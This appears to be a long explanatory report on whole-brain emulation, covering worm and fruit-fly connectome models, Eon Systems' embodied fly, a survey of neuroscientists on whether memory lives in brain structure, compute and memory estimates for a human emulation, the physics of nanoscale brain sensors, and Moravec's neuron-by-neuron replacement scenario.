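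The best-known rule for long-term plasticity depends on timing. A synapse grows stronger if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weaker if it fires just after. Rules like this reproduce what happens when experimenters stimulate neurons in set patterns, but it is unclear whether they hold for the irregular activity of a brain in use. This is difficult to check because imaging a synapse in full detail destroys it, so nobody can follow the same synapses in that detail for days.

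There is some evidence that small errors in the update rules would matter more than small errors in the fast dynamics. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair memory formation, and so does lack of sleep, but people who lose a large piece of brain to injury or surgery can often still think and speak. The comparison is only suggestive, because losing some neurons differs from having every neuron slightly wrong.

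Researchers could measure the rules directly by growing neurons in a dish, stimulating them, chemically fixing them after a set time and recording which molecules have changed. Each neuron would yield one result, because fixing kills it. A million measurements would cost roughly $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many are necessary. Researchers could instead calculate the rules from the molecules up, but that is currently far more expensive. Bartol and colleagues simulated one chain of reactions at a single synapse, and simulating ten seconds took about 2,400 processor-core hours.

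Researchers would not have to work out how neurons behave from scratch for each person. Brains probably differ mostly in their wiring, although genetic differences also affect how neurons behave.

### Forty years of worm models

Even the worm, which looks like the easiest animal to emulate, presents some difficulties. Few of its neurons are thought to spike, and most of the rest pass on smoothly varying voltages. As many as 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age, so a model built from data pooled from several worms does not represent any particular worm.

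OpenWorm, a volunteer-driven project that began in 2011, set out to model the worm from its ion channels to its crawling. Electrical recordings existed for only a small subset of the worm's channels, so the team took many values from other species. The model can produce basic crawling. In the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals run from the nervous system to the body but not back, so it can't reproduce behaviour that depends on what the worm senses.

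BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, closes that loop. Its 136 neurons are divided into compartments less than 2 micrometres long and have 14 types of ion channel. They drive a simulated body with 96 muscles. The virtual worm zigzags towards food much as real worms do. When the team removed the neurons' branches or their connections, the overall pattern of activity broke down and the worm moved forward less well.

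These results are weaker evidence than they may seem that function can be inferred from structure. Zhao and colleagues checked only five neuron models against electrical recordings of the real cells and grouped the other neurons with similar ones. They then used a program to adjust the synapses until the network's activity resembled recorded activity. The synapses stay fixed after that, so the simulated worm cannot learn. The model also contains fewer than half of the worm's neurons, far short of the 90% that Zanichelli and colleagues require of a whole-brain model.

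Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms without modeling the biology, so the networks simulate the worm's brain but do not emulate it. The best networks could predict a worm's brain activity for up to about 20 seconds. Accuracy improved steadily with more data, and by extrapolation, predicting about two minutes would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

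In 2023, Haspel and colleagues proposed systematically stimulating every neuron in the worm to learn how each one turns input into output. They expect this to take thousands of hours of experiments. If it works, it would show which of the details missing from the wiring map matter, at least in an animal whose neurons mostly do not spike.

### A fly brain that responds to sugar

The whole-brain fly model of Shiu and colleagues relies much more on structure. It contains 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synaptic connections, all following the equations above. Its wiring and synapse counts come from the connectome, and the signs come from software that predicts which chemical each neuron releases. The electrical constants come from earlier work on flies. The team adjusted only one number, the 0.275 millivolts per synapse, so that strong activity in sugar-sensing neurons would drive the motor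 neuron MN9 to about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts part of the proboscis, the tube the fly eats with.

The team then checked whether the wiring was responsible by shuffling the connection strengths at random. Activating the sugar-sensing neurons made MN9 fire in every run with the real connectome, but in only one run out of 100 with the shuffled strengths.

Researchers also tested the model's predictions on living flies, using light to activate 106 types of neuron in the brain's feeding region. The model predicted that activating 11 of these types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of them did. Of the 95 types it predicted would have no effect, four also caused extension. The model was therefore right about 95% of the types, but guessing "no effect" every time would have been right about 87%, because only 14 types caused extension. This makes the 10 correct positive predictions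 more impressive than the overall percentage.

The model predicted that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e, which researchers had thought attracted flies to food, would suppress feeding except when the sugar was very strong. Experiments confirmed both the suppression and the exception. In a separate circuit, for cleaning the antennae, two groups of touch neurons connect directly to the same cell, the first with 103 synapses and the second with 78. The model correctly predicted that only the first group would strongly activate the cell, which someone who only counted synapses would probably have got wrong.

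Of the 164 predictions the team could check, 91% were right, or 84% excluding the large screen of feeding neurons. The model's neurons are silent unless stimulated, so inhibiting a resting neuron has no effect, and the model failed on a cell type that probably works by blocking an inhibitor. It also failed on a cell type that seems to depend on neuropeptides, which the model leaves out. When the team treated glutamate as excitatory instead of inhibitory, the share of false alarms in the screen rose from 1% to 16%, and bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding. Getting the sign of a synapse wrong can evidently do more damage than getting its strength moderately wrong, since changing the strength of all synapses by 30% still left at least 85% of the predictions correct.

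The result is good evidence that wiring and signs determine a lot about fast, inborn reactions. It has little bearing on memory, because the runs lasted one second, the synapses never changed, and the team did not test anything an individual fly had learned.

### The fly with a body

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae and then eats. *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) called it "a real uploaded animal" with 91% behaviour accuracy. That figure matches the score Shiu and colleagues got when they tested the predictions of their brain model. Their model had no body, so the figure does not measure how closely the virtual fly behaves like a real one.

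Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how the team joined Shiu and colleagues' brain model to an existing model of the fly's visual system and a simulated body with 87 joints. Events in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activate the matching sensory neurons. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds, then the program reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands to the body. The body then moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses, and the cycle repeats.

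The brain model in Eon Systems' simulated fly influences when the fly turns, walks, grooms or eats. Separate controllers, trained to imitate the movements of real flies, coordinate its legs. A real fly has over 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain, while Eon uses two for steering and one for forward speed. The team chose by hand how strongly these neurons affect movement. Visual input hardly affects the simulated fly's behavior. The model has no plasticity, cannot form long-term memories, and mostly ignores hunger, hormones and other internal states. Eon accepts that the simulation does not prove that structure alone is sufficient.

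Other researchers were more critical. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes an experiment that Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington published about two weeks later. They connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and used deep reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to train a network that translated the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The fly could walk even though the model connected to its body was of a worm's nervous system. The neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga suspects that a random network might also make the fly walk if it were connected to the body the way Eon connected its model, but Eon has not published enough detail for anyone to check.

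The criticism undermines the walking as evidence of an upload, because a trained controller can make almost any brain model look competent. It weakens the earlier feeding results much less, since they involved no such training and disappeared when the team shuffled the connection strengths. Philip Shiu, who now works at Eon, told The Transmitter that the fly was not a full copy and that "digital twin" or "embodied model" might be a better name. Level 3 on Sandberg and Bostrom's ladder requires activity typical of the species, and the brain model arguably falls short even of that because it shows no activity at rest.

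A newer map of the fly's entire nervous system, published in *Nature* in June 2026, may help with the missing body. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* reports that many local circuits in the map share control of behaviour. A model with only a brain and a few command signals leaves out most of those circuits. People also have such circuits in the spinal cord, so a human upload would need some replacement for them.

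### Is structure enough?

An upload of a person has to include what that person has learned, and neuroscientists disagree about whether a preserved brain contains it in readable form. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 neuroscientists for *What are memories made of?* (2025). Of those who answered, 70.5% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in which neurons connect and how strongly. Only 45.6% agreed that someone could, in principle, read a specific memory from a static snapshot of the brain, even one that included its molecules, and 32.1% disagreed.

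The survey also asked for probabilities, assuming ideal preservation with the aldehyde-stabilized method.

| Claim | Median probability |
|---|---|
| The preserved brain retains enough to decode at least some long-term memories | 41% |
| An emulation with the original's long-term memories is possible, using recordings only from other members of the species | 40% |
| The same, with recordings from that individual's own brain cells | 62% |

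The first median is a poor summary because the answers clustered around 10% and 75%. The jump from 40% to 62% suggests that many neuroscientists expect an individual's recordings to contain information missing from structure and species averages. Researchers who study memory storage gave a lower median for decoding than the others (30% against 50%), but the difference could be due to chance. Only 12% of those researchers and 7% of the other neuroscientists replied to the invitation, so the results may not represent the field.

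Long-term memory probably has a stable physical basis. In some heart operations, surgeons cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patient wakes up with old memories intact, so those memories cannot depend on uninterrupted activity. But cold also makes some dendritic spines, the small bumps on which many synapses sit, disappear and grow back in the same places when the tissue warms. Something besides the visible spine must store its position. Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019), in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, found that the great majority of studies support a role for synapses, though the evidence is not conclusive.

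Even with the necessary information, researchers may not be able to build a working model without understanding the brain much better. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* discusses davidad's plan, which aims to make human uploads possible before 2040 if funding is unlimited. One way to build such an upload would be to copy the brain's parts and connections without working out what each circuit is for. Critics of this approach expect that researchers will first have to reverse-engineer the brain, finding out what its circuits do and how they work.

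The critics point to cases where a simple behaviour has a strange cause. During suckling, certain neurons release a pulse of the hormone oxytocin every few minutes, which makes the milk flow. Researchers took decades to reproduce those pulses in a model based on the neurons' properties. In the 2008 model that succeeded, the cells release chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals. Those researchers knew what they were trying to explain, but someone with a faulty model of an unfamiliar circuit would not even know that something was missing.

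Learning over hours causes a similar problem. An animal that feels sick a few hours after trying a new food will avoid that food later. Adaikkan and Rosenblum found a likely mechanism in the insular cortex, where a new taste triggers two chemical changes within half an hour. One fades after about three hours and the other after about eight. If experimenters tested those neurons for only a few seconds at a time, the results would seem to make no sense. The brain may contain many such oddities, in which case cataloguing its parts would be no easier than understanding its circuits.

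One reply is that researchers have not managed to emulate the worm more for lack of tools than for lack of understanding. They first used optogenetics in worms in 2005, and recording most of a moving worm's neurons is still difficult. davidad, who has worked on emulating the worm, remains optimistic.

A more radical reply is that neither approach is necessary. Researchers could train an artificial network on an animal's behaviour and brain activity until it acted like the animal, then train a second network to predict the first network's settings from a brain scan. This would avoid much of the neuroscience, but researchers would need to both record and scan many animals. The result could also merely simulate the animal and fail in situations outside its training.

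The fly model supports the optimists on quick reactions, since Shiu and colleagues used it to predict the effects of neurons whose role nobody had described. The critics' case is stronger for processes that take hours or days, where there are no comparable successes and modellers have to wait longer to discover each mistake. Both camps agree that the next step is to map a human connectome, because either approach needs one.

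### Testing an emulation

The field has no standard test of whether an emulation is accurate. The easiest check is to hide part of a recording and see whether the model predicts it, but a network that has only learned the usual patterns can pass. Interfering with the brain is a harder test. If silencing a neuron changes the behaviour of the animal and the model in the same way, the model probably captures some of the causes of that behaviour. Modellers should also run the test with scrambled wiring, as Shiu and colleagues did, to check that the result depends on the connectome.

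None of this would show that an emulation has kept an individual's memories. To test that, researchers could teach an animal something that others of its species don't know, such as the way through a particular maze, then preserve and scan its brain and see whether the emulation can find its way through a virtual copy of the maze. Nobody has done this experiment, but it would be a far more direct test than a survey of whether structure is enough.

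Tests of learning would take longer. Destructive scanning destroys the original brain, so researchers couldn't directly check whether an emulation changes over a month as the original would have. They could instead compare groups of emulated animals with groups of living ones, which would reveal a general fault in the update rules but could miss one that affects a single individual.

### Computing power and memory

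Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that running a detailed model of a human brain at normal speed would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. The model divides each neuron into five compartments with Hodgkin–Huxley channels, includes short-term but not long-term plasticity, and updates everything 10,000 times a second. Nearly all the work is in the synapses:

Synapses: 1.7 × 10¹⁴ × 80,000 operations per second ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹

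Neurons: 8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 3.45 million operations per second ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷

An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 6.7 × 10¹³ operations of this kind per second, so the arithmetic alone would need about 209,000 of them. But at 16 bytes per synapse, the chips would also have to read 2.7 × 10¹⁹ bytes from memory every second, which would take about nine million H100s.

Most of those updates are unnecessary, because a typical neuron fires only about once a second and its synapses do very little in between. An event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, calculating in one step how far the synapse's state has decayed since the last spike. This takes about 100 operations per spike, so at one spike per second the work per synapse falls 800-fold. The voltages inside the neurons still need constant updating, so the total falls only about 40-fold, to about 3.2 × 10¹⁷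 operations per second. Sending spikes between thousands of chips would offset part of that reduction.

At that point about 4,800 H100s could do the arithmetic, but they could not hold the brain. The state of every synapse has to stay in memory whether or not the synapse is active:

1.7 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 16 bytes ≈ 2.7 petabytes

With 80 gigabytes on each chip, that takes 34,000 H100s. Long-term plasticity would roughly double the memory, because each synapse would also need a record of its recent history, and would raise the number of chips to about 68,000. Newer chips with 288 gigabytes would reduce that to 19,000. Storing values less precisely would also save memory, as would deleting the weakest synapses, though nobody has shown that a brain model would still behave correctly without them. If the brain has 1,000 trillion synapses, the highest estimate, all these memory figures are about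 six times too low.

Companies already run AI clusters with tens of thousands of chips, so the hardware for one emulation is expensive but obtainable. Speed is less certain. The chips have to exchange spikes after every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, which would probably limit a detailed emulation to about five times the speed of a living brain. In 2024, researchers simulated 86 billion much simpler neurons on 14,000 graphics chips, and the model ran about 120 times slower than a real brain.

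## How devices could reach, power and read every living neuron

Non-destructive scanning and gradual replacement both need instruments that can read tens of billions of working neurons without harming them or changing how they behave. These instruments could also record neural activity, which a preserved brain no longer has.

### Why scanners outside the head fall short

A living brain moves constantly. Sandberg and Bostrom cite measurements in cats in which each pulse of blood moved the tissue by 110 to 266 micrometres and each breath moved it by 300 to 950 micrometres. The tissue may hold still for as little as 5 to 20 milliseconds, so a scanner must either finish in that time or track the movement precisely. The team that made the measurements suggested using a bypass pump to keep the blood flowing steadily, but that would remove only one of the obstacles.

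Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that MRI is the only method that might, even in principle, work from outside the head. Light scatters too much to cross 150 millimetres of brain, and X-rays strong enough to image the tissue would injure it. The X-ray images that show single synapses came from frozen samples, so they don't show that X-rays could safely image a living brain.

MRI picks up radio signals from the hydrogen in water, and water molecules drift during the measurement. Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues (2013), in *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording*, calculate how far they typically get:

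d = √(6 × D × t)

Here t is the length of the measurement and D, 2,300 square micrometres per second, is how fast water diffuses. The blur is about 37 micrometres for a 100-millisecond measurement and 12 micrometres for a 10-millisecond one. Sandberg and Bostrom give a limit of 7.7 micrometres, which corresponds to about 4 milliseconds, so the two sources roughly agree. By the same formula, the scanner would have to finish in 16 billionths of a second to reach the 15 nanometres needed to tell synapses apart. It would also detect almost no signal, because halving the width of a voxel cuts the signal eightfold relative to the noise. One team reached a resolution of about 3.5 micrometres with tiny coils and very strong magnetic gradients, but the image took 30 hours.

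Two-photon microscopy needs at least one laser pulse per neuron for each frame, so recording a mouse's brain at a thousand frames a second would put about 10 watts into it. Marblestone and colleagues estimate that the brain can safely take 0.04 watts. Much brighter dyes might reduce the power to around 0.1 watts, but the light would still penetrate only a millimetre or two. Ultrasound at 100 megahertz could resolve details about 15 micrometres across, but brain tissue weakens it 100,000-fold per centimetre.

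Most of these problems are easier to solve when the sensors sit next to the cells they measure, so proposals for reading a whole living brain put the sensors inside the brain.

### How close a sensor has to be

An electrode touching the outside of a neuron picks up spikes of 0.1 to 1 millivolt. The signal shrinks to 37% of its strength with every 28 micrometres of distance, and the background noise is 10 to 20 microvolts. If the signal at the cell's surface is 100 times the noise, which is better than current electrodes manage, the farthest neuron that the electrode can detect is at a distance of

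28 micrometres × ln(100) ≈ 130 micrometres

One experiment detected few neurons more than 100 micrometres from an electrode and none beyond 160. Better electrodes would not help much, because a tenfold improvement in the signal-to-noise ratio extends the range only to about 190 micrometres.

In mouse cortex, about 800 neurons lie within 130 micrometres of an electrode, too many to distinguish from its signal. Marblestone and colleagues calculate that the electrode can pick up at most about 40,000 bits a second from the 400 farthest neurons, while an uncompressed record of their spikes at each millisecond would take 400,000. They estimate that one electrode could in practice record at most about 100 neurons, and software at the time could separate perhaps 10. A human brain would therefore need 860 million electrodes at 100 neurons each, or 8.6 billion at 10 each.

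If each electrode had its own wire, the wires would have to be very thin. Marblestone and colleagues assume, as a first guess, that devices should take up no more than 1% of the brain's volume. For 7.5 million electrodes in a mouse, this allows wires with a radius of about 200 nanometres. In a human brain, 8.6 billion wires averaging 6 centimetres long would need a radius of about 90 nanometres. A wire that thin would buckle if pushed into the brain, because the force a wire can bear before buckling is proportional to the fourth power of its radius. It might be possible to pull such wires into place or thread them through the blood vessels.

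Even perfect recordings of this kind would show only when each neuron fired. To predict a neuron's behaviour, a device must also measure its inputs. In *Uploading by the Nanoreplacement Procedure*, Strout (1995) pointed out that a neuron's inputs can be many millimetres away and its outputs up to a metre away. A single machine smaller than a cell could not reach them all.

*Human Brain/Cloud Interface* proposes to get around this with many nanorobots per neuron. One, an "endoneurobot", would sit where the axon begins and record the spikes. About 2,800 smaller "synaptobots" would settle at the neuron's synapses, and a third type would occupy the glia. The nanorobots would sense voltage with transistors about 15 nanometres across, taking a reading at least every tenth of a millisecond. They could also feel the shape of a synapse with a fine moving tip, covering a patch 1.4 micrometres square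 in about two seconds. This is a design on paper, and it doesn't establish that anyone could build the nanorobots.

### Getting in through the blood

Blood vessels reach every part of the brain. Estimates of the distance between neighbouring capillaries range from 40 to 73 micrometres, so no neuron is more than a few cells away from one. But the narrowest capillaries are only 3 to 4 micrometres wide. An endoneurobot with a volume of 10 cubic micrometres would be about 2.2 micrometres across, small enough to pass through them. A cubic device 10 micrometres wide would get stuck unless it could deform as a blood cell does. Devices that blocked many capillaries at once could cause a stroke.

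The next obstacle is the blood-brain barrier, the tightly joined layer of cells that lines the brain's vessels and keeps out about 98% of small molecules. White blood cells 7 to 10 micrometres wide can cross such vessel walls because the wall's cells separate and then close behind them. Nanorobots might cross the same way or travel inside an immune cell. Macrophages, immune cells that normally swallow debris, can take in objects up to at least 20 micrometres across. Doctors can also temporarily open the barrier with ultrasound or mannitol, a sugar alcohol. But many devices might never reach the barrier, since at least 90% of nanoparticles injected into a vein end up in other organs.

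*Human Brain/Cloud Interface* proposes using about a trillion carrier robots to deliver the synaptobots, with each carrier making roughly ten round trips and carrying 24 synaptobots at a time. The synaptobots then travel along the inside of the neuron at no more than a micrometre per second, about as fast as the cell's own mitochondria. At that speed, reaching the end of a 10-centimetre axon takes 28 hours. Installation would therefore take days at least, which is not a major obstacle if the patient can live normally in the meantime.

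### Room in the tissue

Brain cells are packed so closely that a device a micrometre wide has to push them apart or go inside one. If each neuron got one device the size of a 10-micrometre cube, the total would be

86 billion × 1,000 cubic micrometres = 86 cubic centimetres

or about 7% of the brain. The 1% limit would allow only 12 cubic centimetres, which is a cube of about 5 micrometres per neuron.

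Nobody knows whether 1% is the right limit. The experiments that Marblestone and colleagues cite displaced less than 0.1% of the brain in rats and less than 0.01% in monkeys, so they provide little evidence about the effects of displacing 7%. A brain might tolerate more if the devices arrived slowly enough for it to adapt. The devices' shape also matters, because a thin sheet that cut through long axons would do serious damage despite its small volume.

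Synaptobots are much smaller, at half a cubic micrometre each, but the proposal calls for 242 trillion of them:

2.42 × 10¹⁴ × 0.5 cubic micrometres = 121 cubic centimetres

The carriers add 20 cubic centimetres and the two larger types about 2, bringing the total to roughly 12% of the brain's volume. To meet the 1% limit, a synaptobot would have to shrink to less than a tenth of its planned volume. It would then be smaller than the space the design allots to its onboard computers, most of which are spares.

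The brain also reacts to implants, and glia often form a scar around them that can separate the electrodes from the neurons. Arrays with an electrode at the tip of each needle have lasted up to 18 months in monkeys, while arrays with several electrodes along each shaft have lasted up to four months in rats. Softer materials seem to do better. Researchers have injected a flexible electronic mesh through a needle as thin as 100 micrometres, and *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* cites a study in which such meshes stayed in brain tissue for at least a year without scarring or signs of a lasting immune response. This is encouraging for soft implants, but it doesn't show how the brain would react to billions of separate devices, many of them inside its cells.

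### How much heat is safe

All the power the devices use inside the brain becomes heat, except what leaves as light or sound. Suppose they are allowed 2 watts in total, a tenth of what the brain itself uses. That is 23 picowatts (trillionths of a watt) per neuron, or 12 femtowatts (quadrillionths of a watt) per synapse if it is divided among 170 trillion synapses instead.

Blood flow removes most of the heat. With the values that Marblestone and colleagues use, it carries away about 0.038 watts per gram of tissue for each degree of warming. If the devices spread their 2 watts evenly through 1,200 grams of brain, the temperature rises by

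2 ÷ (1,200 × 0.038) ≈ 0.04 °C

The same paper takes 2 °C of warming as the most that brain tissue can stand for hours without severe damage, which by this formula would allow about 90 watts. That is too much for permanent use, because it is several times the brain's own heat output and the rest of the body would have to get rid of it. In *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, Freitas (1999) proposes more cautious limits, which fall from a million watts per cubic metre for a single cell to a thousand for the whole body. His rule gives about 3.5 watts for a volume the size of the brain, so 2 watts looks safe by either standard.

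The devices should also stay well below the damage threshold because ion channels work faster when they are warmer. A temperature change of a degree or more has an appreciable effect, so devices that heated the brain that much would record neurons that no longer behaved normally.

A power limit that is safe for one device can be dangerous for billions. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* allows a nanorobot of one cubic micrometre about 1,000 picowatts, because at that power its surface would not burn the surrounding tissue. One such machine per neuron, all running at that limit, would together produce 86 watts.

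### The energy allowed for each bit

Whether 2 watts is enough depends on what the devices record. The minimum useful record is whether each neuron spiked in each millisecond, which takes 1,000 bits per neuron per second. Compression can reduce this a great deal, because neurons don't spike in most milliseconds. If a neuron fires five times a second at random, its record contains only about 45 bits of information per second. A full voltage trace, with 10,000 readings a second of 10 bits each, takes 100,000 bits per neuron per second.

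*Non-Destructive Whole-Brain Monitoring Using Nanorobots* (Martins, Erlhagen and Freitas, 2012) estimates that a device at every synapse, recording each arriving spike, would produce 5.52 × 10¹⁶ bits per second for the whole brain. Dividing 2 watts by each data rate gives the energy available per bit, here in femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules).

| What the devices record | Bits per second, whole brain | Energy allowed per bit |
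|---|---|---|
| Spikes of each neuron, compressed | 3.9 × 10¹² | 510 femtojoules |
| Spikes of each neuron, uncompressed | 8.6 × 10¹³ | 23 femtojoules |
| Full voltage trace of each neuron | 8.6 × 10¹⁵ | 0.23 femtojoules |
| Spikes arriving at each synapse | 5.5 × 10¹⁶ | 0.036 femtojoules |
| Full voltage trace at each synapse | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | 0.00012 femtojoules |

In 2013, a single operation on one bit in an ordinary digital chip took about 1 femtojoule, including the wiring. Within the budget, such chips could perform about 23 operations on each uncompressed spike bit, or 500 on each compressed one. That is a tight limit, since a real device needs many operations to detect, store and send a spike. The radio tags used to label goods take about 78,000 femtojoules per bit. The digital chips could not process full voltage traces within the budget, because even one operation per bit would use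 four times the energy allowed.

Electronics could become much more efficient before reaching physical limits. The theoretical minimum for erasing a bit is about 0.000003 femtojoules, and Marblestone and colleagues think that an ambitious but realistic device might need some 60 times that, or roughly 0.00017 femtojoules. Everything in the table would then be possible except the last row, a full voltage trace at every synapse, which would still exceed 2 watts.

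Such a trace is probably unnecessary. Martins and colleagues call even their much lower figure an upper limit, because each neuron sends the same spike to thousands of synapses and the device at each synapse reports it again. Their estimate also implies about 18 spikes per second at each synapse, several times the usual resting rate in human patients. Recording each spike once, at the neuron that fired it, and having the synaptobots report only changes in their synapses would produce less data. If every synapse sent 10 bits a minute, these reports would total about 3 × 10¹³ bits per second, less than the uncompressed spike data, but the devices would miss some of the faster variation in how synapses respond.

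A device usually has to amplify a spike before processing it digitally. For an electrode outside the cell, amplification takes far more power than processing. An amplifier quiet enough to pick out such weak signals needs at least 60,000 picowatts. If each electrode recorded 10 neurons, amplification alone would take more than 500 watts for a human brain.

A sensor inside the neuron would need much less power. The voltage there swings by about 100 millivolts during a spike, so the amplifier could tolerate perhaps a hundred times as much noise. The minimum power falls with the square of the noise, to about 6 picowatts in this case. Real amplifiers need 6 to 10 times the minimum, so the sensor would still exceed the limit of 23 picowatts per neuron, but by a factor of about two instead of about 2,000 for electrodes outside the cell. Placing sensors inside cells is more invasive, but it may be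 the only way to limit the heat.

### Getting power in and data out

Supplying 23 picowatts may be easier than designing a sensor that can work with so little power. A magnetic coil 10 micrometres across would collect only about 0.015 picowatts, even in a strong and rapidly alternating field. Light could supply more. A solar cell of the same width would need only about 0.7 watts per square metre of light to produce 23 picowatts, but that light would have to reach the middle of the brain.

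The devices could run on glucose, which is already in the brain, but they would compete with the neurons for it. The glucose fuel cells that Marblestone and colleagues describe produced a steady 3.4 microwatts per square centimetre, so a 10-micrometre cube covered with them on all six sides would get about 20 picowatts. Ultrasound is another candidate. The design for "neural dust", sensors 10 to 100 micrometres across that float freely in the tissue, uses it for both power and communication.

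Radio is a poor way to get the data out. Transmitters that share a frequency must be about a wavelength apart to work independently, and at 10 gigahertz the wavelength is 3 centimetres. Higher frequencies have shorter wavelengths but penetrate less tissue. Marblestone and colleagues conclude that radio could not carry the activity of even a mouse's brain.

Ultrasound at 10 megahertz has a wavelength of only 0.15 millimetres, so many transmitters could work side by side. A signal from 5 centimetres deep would arrive with about 0.3% of its original power. The skull weakens ultrasound far more than brain tissue does, so the receivers would have to be underneath it. Infrared light also allows many separate channels, because light from each transmitter scatters along different paths. In a human-sized brain, though, signals from the centre would probably need relays.

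Optical or electrical fibres avoid these losses. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a fibre network with a volume of 30 cubic centimetres and a capacity of 10¹⁸ bits per second. They worry that running it inside the blood vessels could impede blood flow, because it would take up about 41% of the brain's blood volume. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* repeats the 30 cubic centimetre figure.

The number comes from a design by Freitas for the entire body. It has a fine grid of fibres 100 micrometres apart and three coarser grids that collect the traffic. Together, the grids fill about 30 cubic centimetres of a 100-litre body. The brain's share would be about 0.4 cubic centimetres, or half a percent of its blood volume. This mostly removes the concern about blood flow, but someone would still have to place more than a billion junctions throughout living tissue.

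In the same design, nanorobots send their data by sound to the nearest junction, which in the brain would serve about 70 neurons. The sound links can carry about a million bits per second per junction. That is plenty for spikes, but nanorobots would have to plug directly into the network to send voltage traces. Across the brain, the sound would use about 0.7 watts, a third of the power budget. The fibres would use very little power if they needed only 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, as Freitas assumes, but that is roughly the theoretical minimum, and real fibres and switches would need more.

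The devices could also store their recordings instead of sending them. Marblestone and colleagues discuss a "molecular ticker tape", in which an engineered enzyme copies a known strand of DNA and makes more mistakes when the neuron is active. The pattern of mistakes then records when the neuron fired. This would take little energy and almost no space, and every neuron would make its own recorder. But the copies in a cell drift out of step, so they would need to be synchronised to resolve events less than 10 milliseconds apart for more than a few seconds. Reading the DNA also requires extracting it, which rules the method out for gradual replacement. It could help with destructive scanning, since a person could carry the recorders for a while before the brain was preserved.

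Eth (2017) argues in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* that nobody is likely to emulate a brain by any method without nanoscale probes, because much of the brain's processing happens inside synapses and researchers need to watch it there. If so, destructive scanning would depend on such devices as gradual replacement does, though it might need them only in tissue samples or in animals.

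### What existing devices can do

Real devices are still very far from these designs. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recording has improved about a hundredfold since 2008, taking into account both the number of neurons and the sampling speed, but no method can yet follow single spikes across the whole brain of any animal.

| Technology | Neurons reached | Reads or writes |
|---|---|---|
| High-density electrode probes | Several thousand at once | Reads single spikes |
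| Calcium imaging | About 1 million in mouse cortex, nearly all in a larval zebrafish | Reads, but usually too slowly for single spikes |
| Voltage imaging | Tens of thousands | Reads single spikes |
| Optogenetics | Chosen neurons or types of neuron | Writes |
| Injected electronic mesh | Individual neurons, followed for eight months or more | Both |

The two imaging methods can cover far more cells than electrodes can, but only near the surface or in a small, transparent animal, because the microscope needs a clear view of the tissue. They also usually depend on fluorescent proteins that researchers add to neurons by genetic engineering.

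Electrodes are the main option for recording individual neurons in people. Neuralink's first human implants had 1,024 electrodes on flexible threads, and people with paralysis have used the recordings to control computers. Implanted electrodes have typically picked up one or two neurons each, so an implant of that size reads perhaps one or two thousand of the brain's 86 billion neurons. Marblestone and colleagues found that the number of neurons researchers could record with wired electrodes had doubled every seven years since the 1950s. At that pace, going from 5,000 neurons to the whole brain would take 24 doublings, or about 170 years. Progress has been faster since 2008, but new kinds of device would probably help more than adding electrodes to the old ones.

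One new kind of device travels through the blood. In 2025 Deblina Sarkar's group at MIT attached cell-sized electronic devices to immune cells and injected them into the veins of mice. The immune cells carried the devices across the blood-brain barrier to an inflamed spot in the brain, where near-infrared light from outside the head powered them and they stimulated nearby neurons. The experiment is good evidence that small electronics can reach the brain without surgery. However, these devices only stimulate neurons and don't record from them. They also gathered at the inflamed spot, whereas reading a whole brain would require a device at every neuron, with a power supply and a way to transmit what it recorded.

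## How a living neuron would be copied and replaced

Suppose the devices work, stay cool enough and have reached every neuron. Replacing a neuron would then take seven steps:

1. Record the signals that the neuron receives and sends.
2. Fit a model that predicts its output from its inputs.
3. Run the model alongside the cell and compare the two.
4. Let the model override the cell for a moment.
5. Make the override permanent.
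6. Remove the cell.
7. Move on to the next one.

### Layer by layer or neuron by neuron

The best-known version of this cycle comes from Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article adapted from the book, describes an operation on a patient who is awake, with only the skull numbed. A robot surgeon opens the skull and rests a hand covered in microscopic instruments on the brain. The instruments map the chemistry of the first few millimetres by magnetic resonance and pick up the pulses passing between neurons. From these measurements and a general knowledge of brain anatomy, the surgeon writes a program that models the top layer of tissue. A computer beside the patient runs the program on copies of the inputs the real tissue receives. A screen highlights any differences between the program's output and the tissue's, and the surgeon adjusts the program until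 they nearly match.

The patient then tests the simulation with a button. While the patient holds it down, electrodes in the hand replace the layer's own signals with the program's output wherever the layer connects to the rest of the brain. The patient can press and release the button repeatedly and should feel no difference. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent. The old tissue still reacts to its inputs, but its output no longer has any effect, so the hand cuts it away and sucks out the cells. The hand then sinks a fraction of a millimetre and starts on the next layer. When the skull is empty, the surgeon withdraws the hand, the body dies, and the surgeon connects the computer to a new body.

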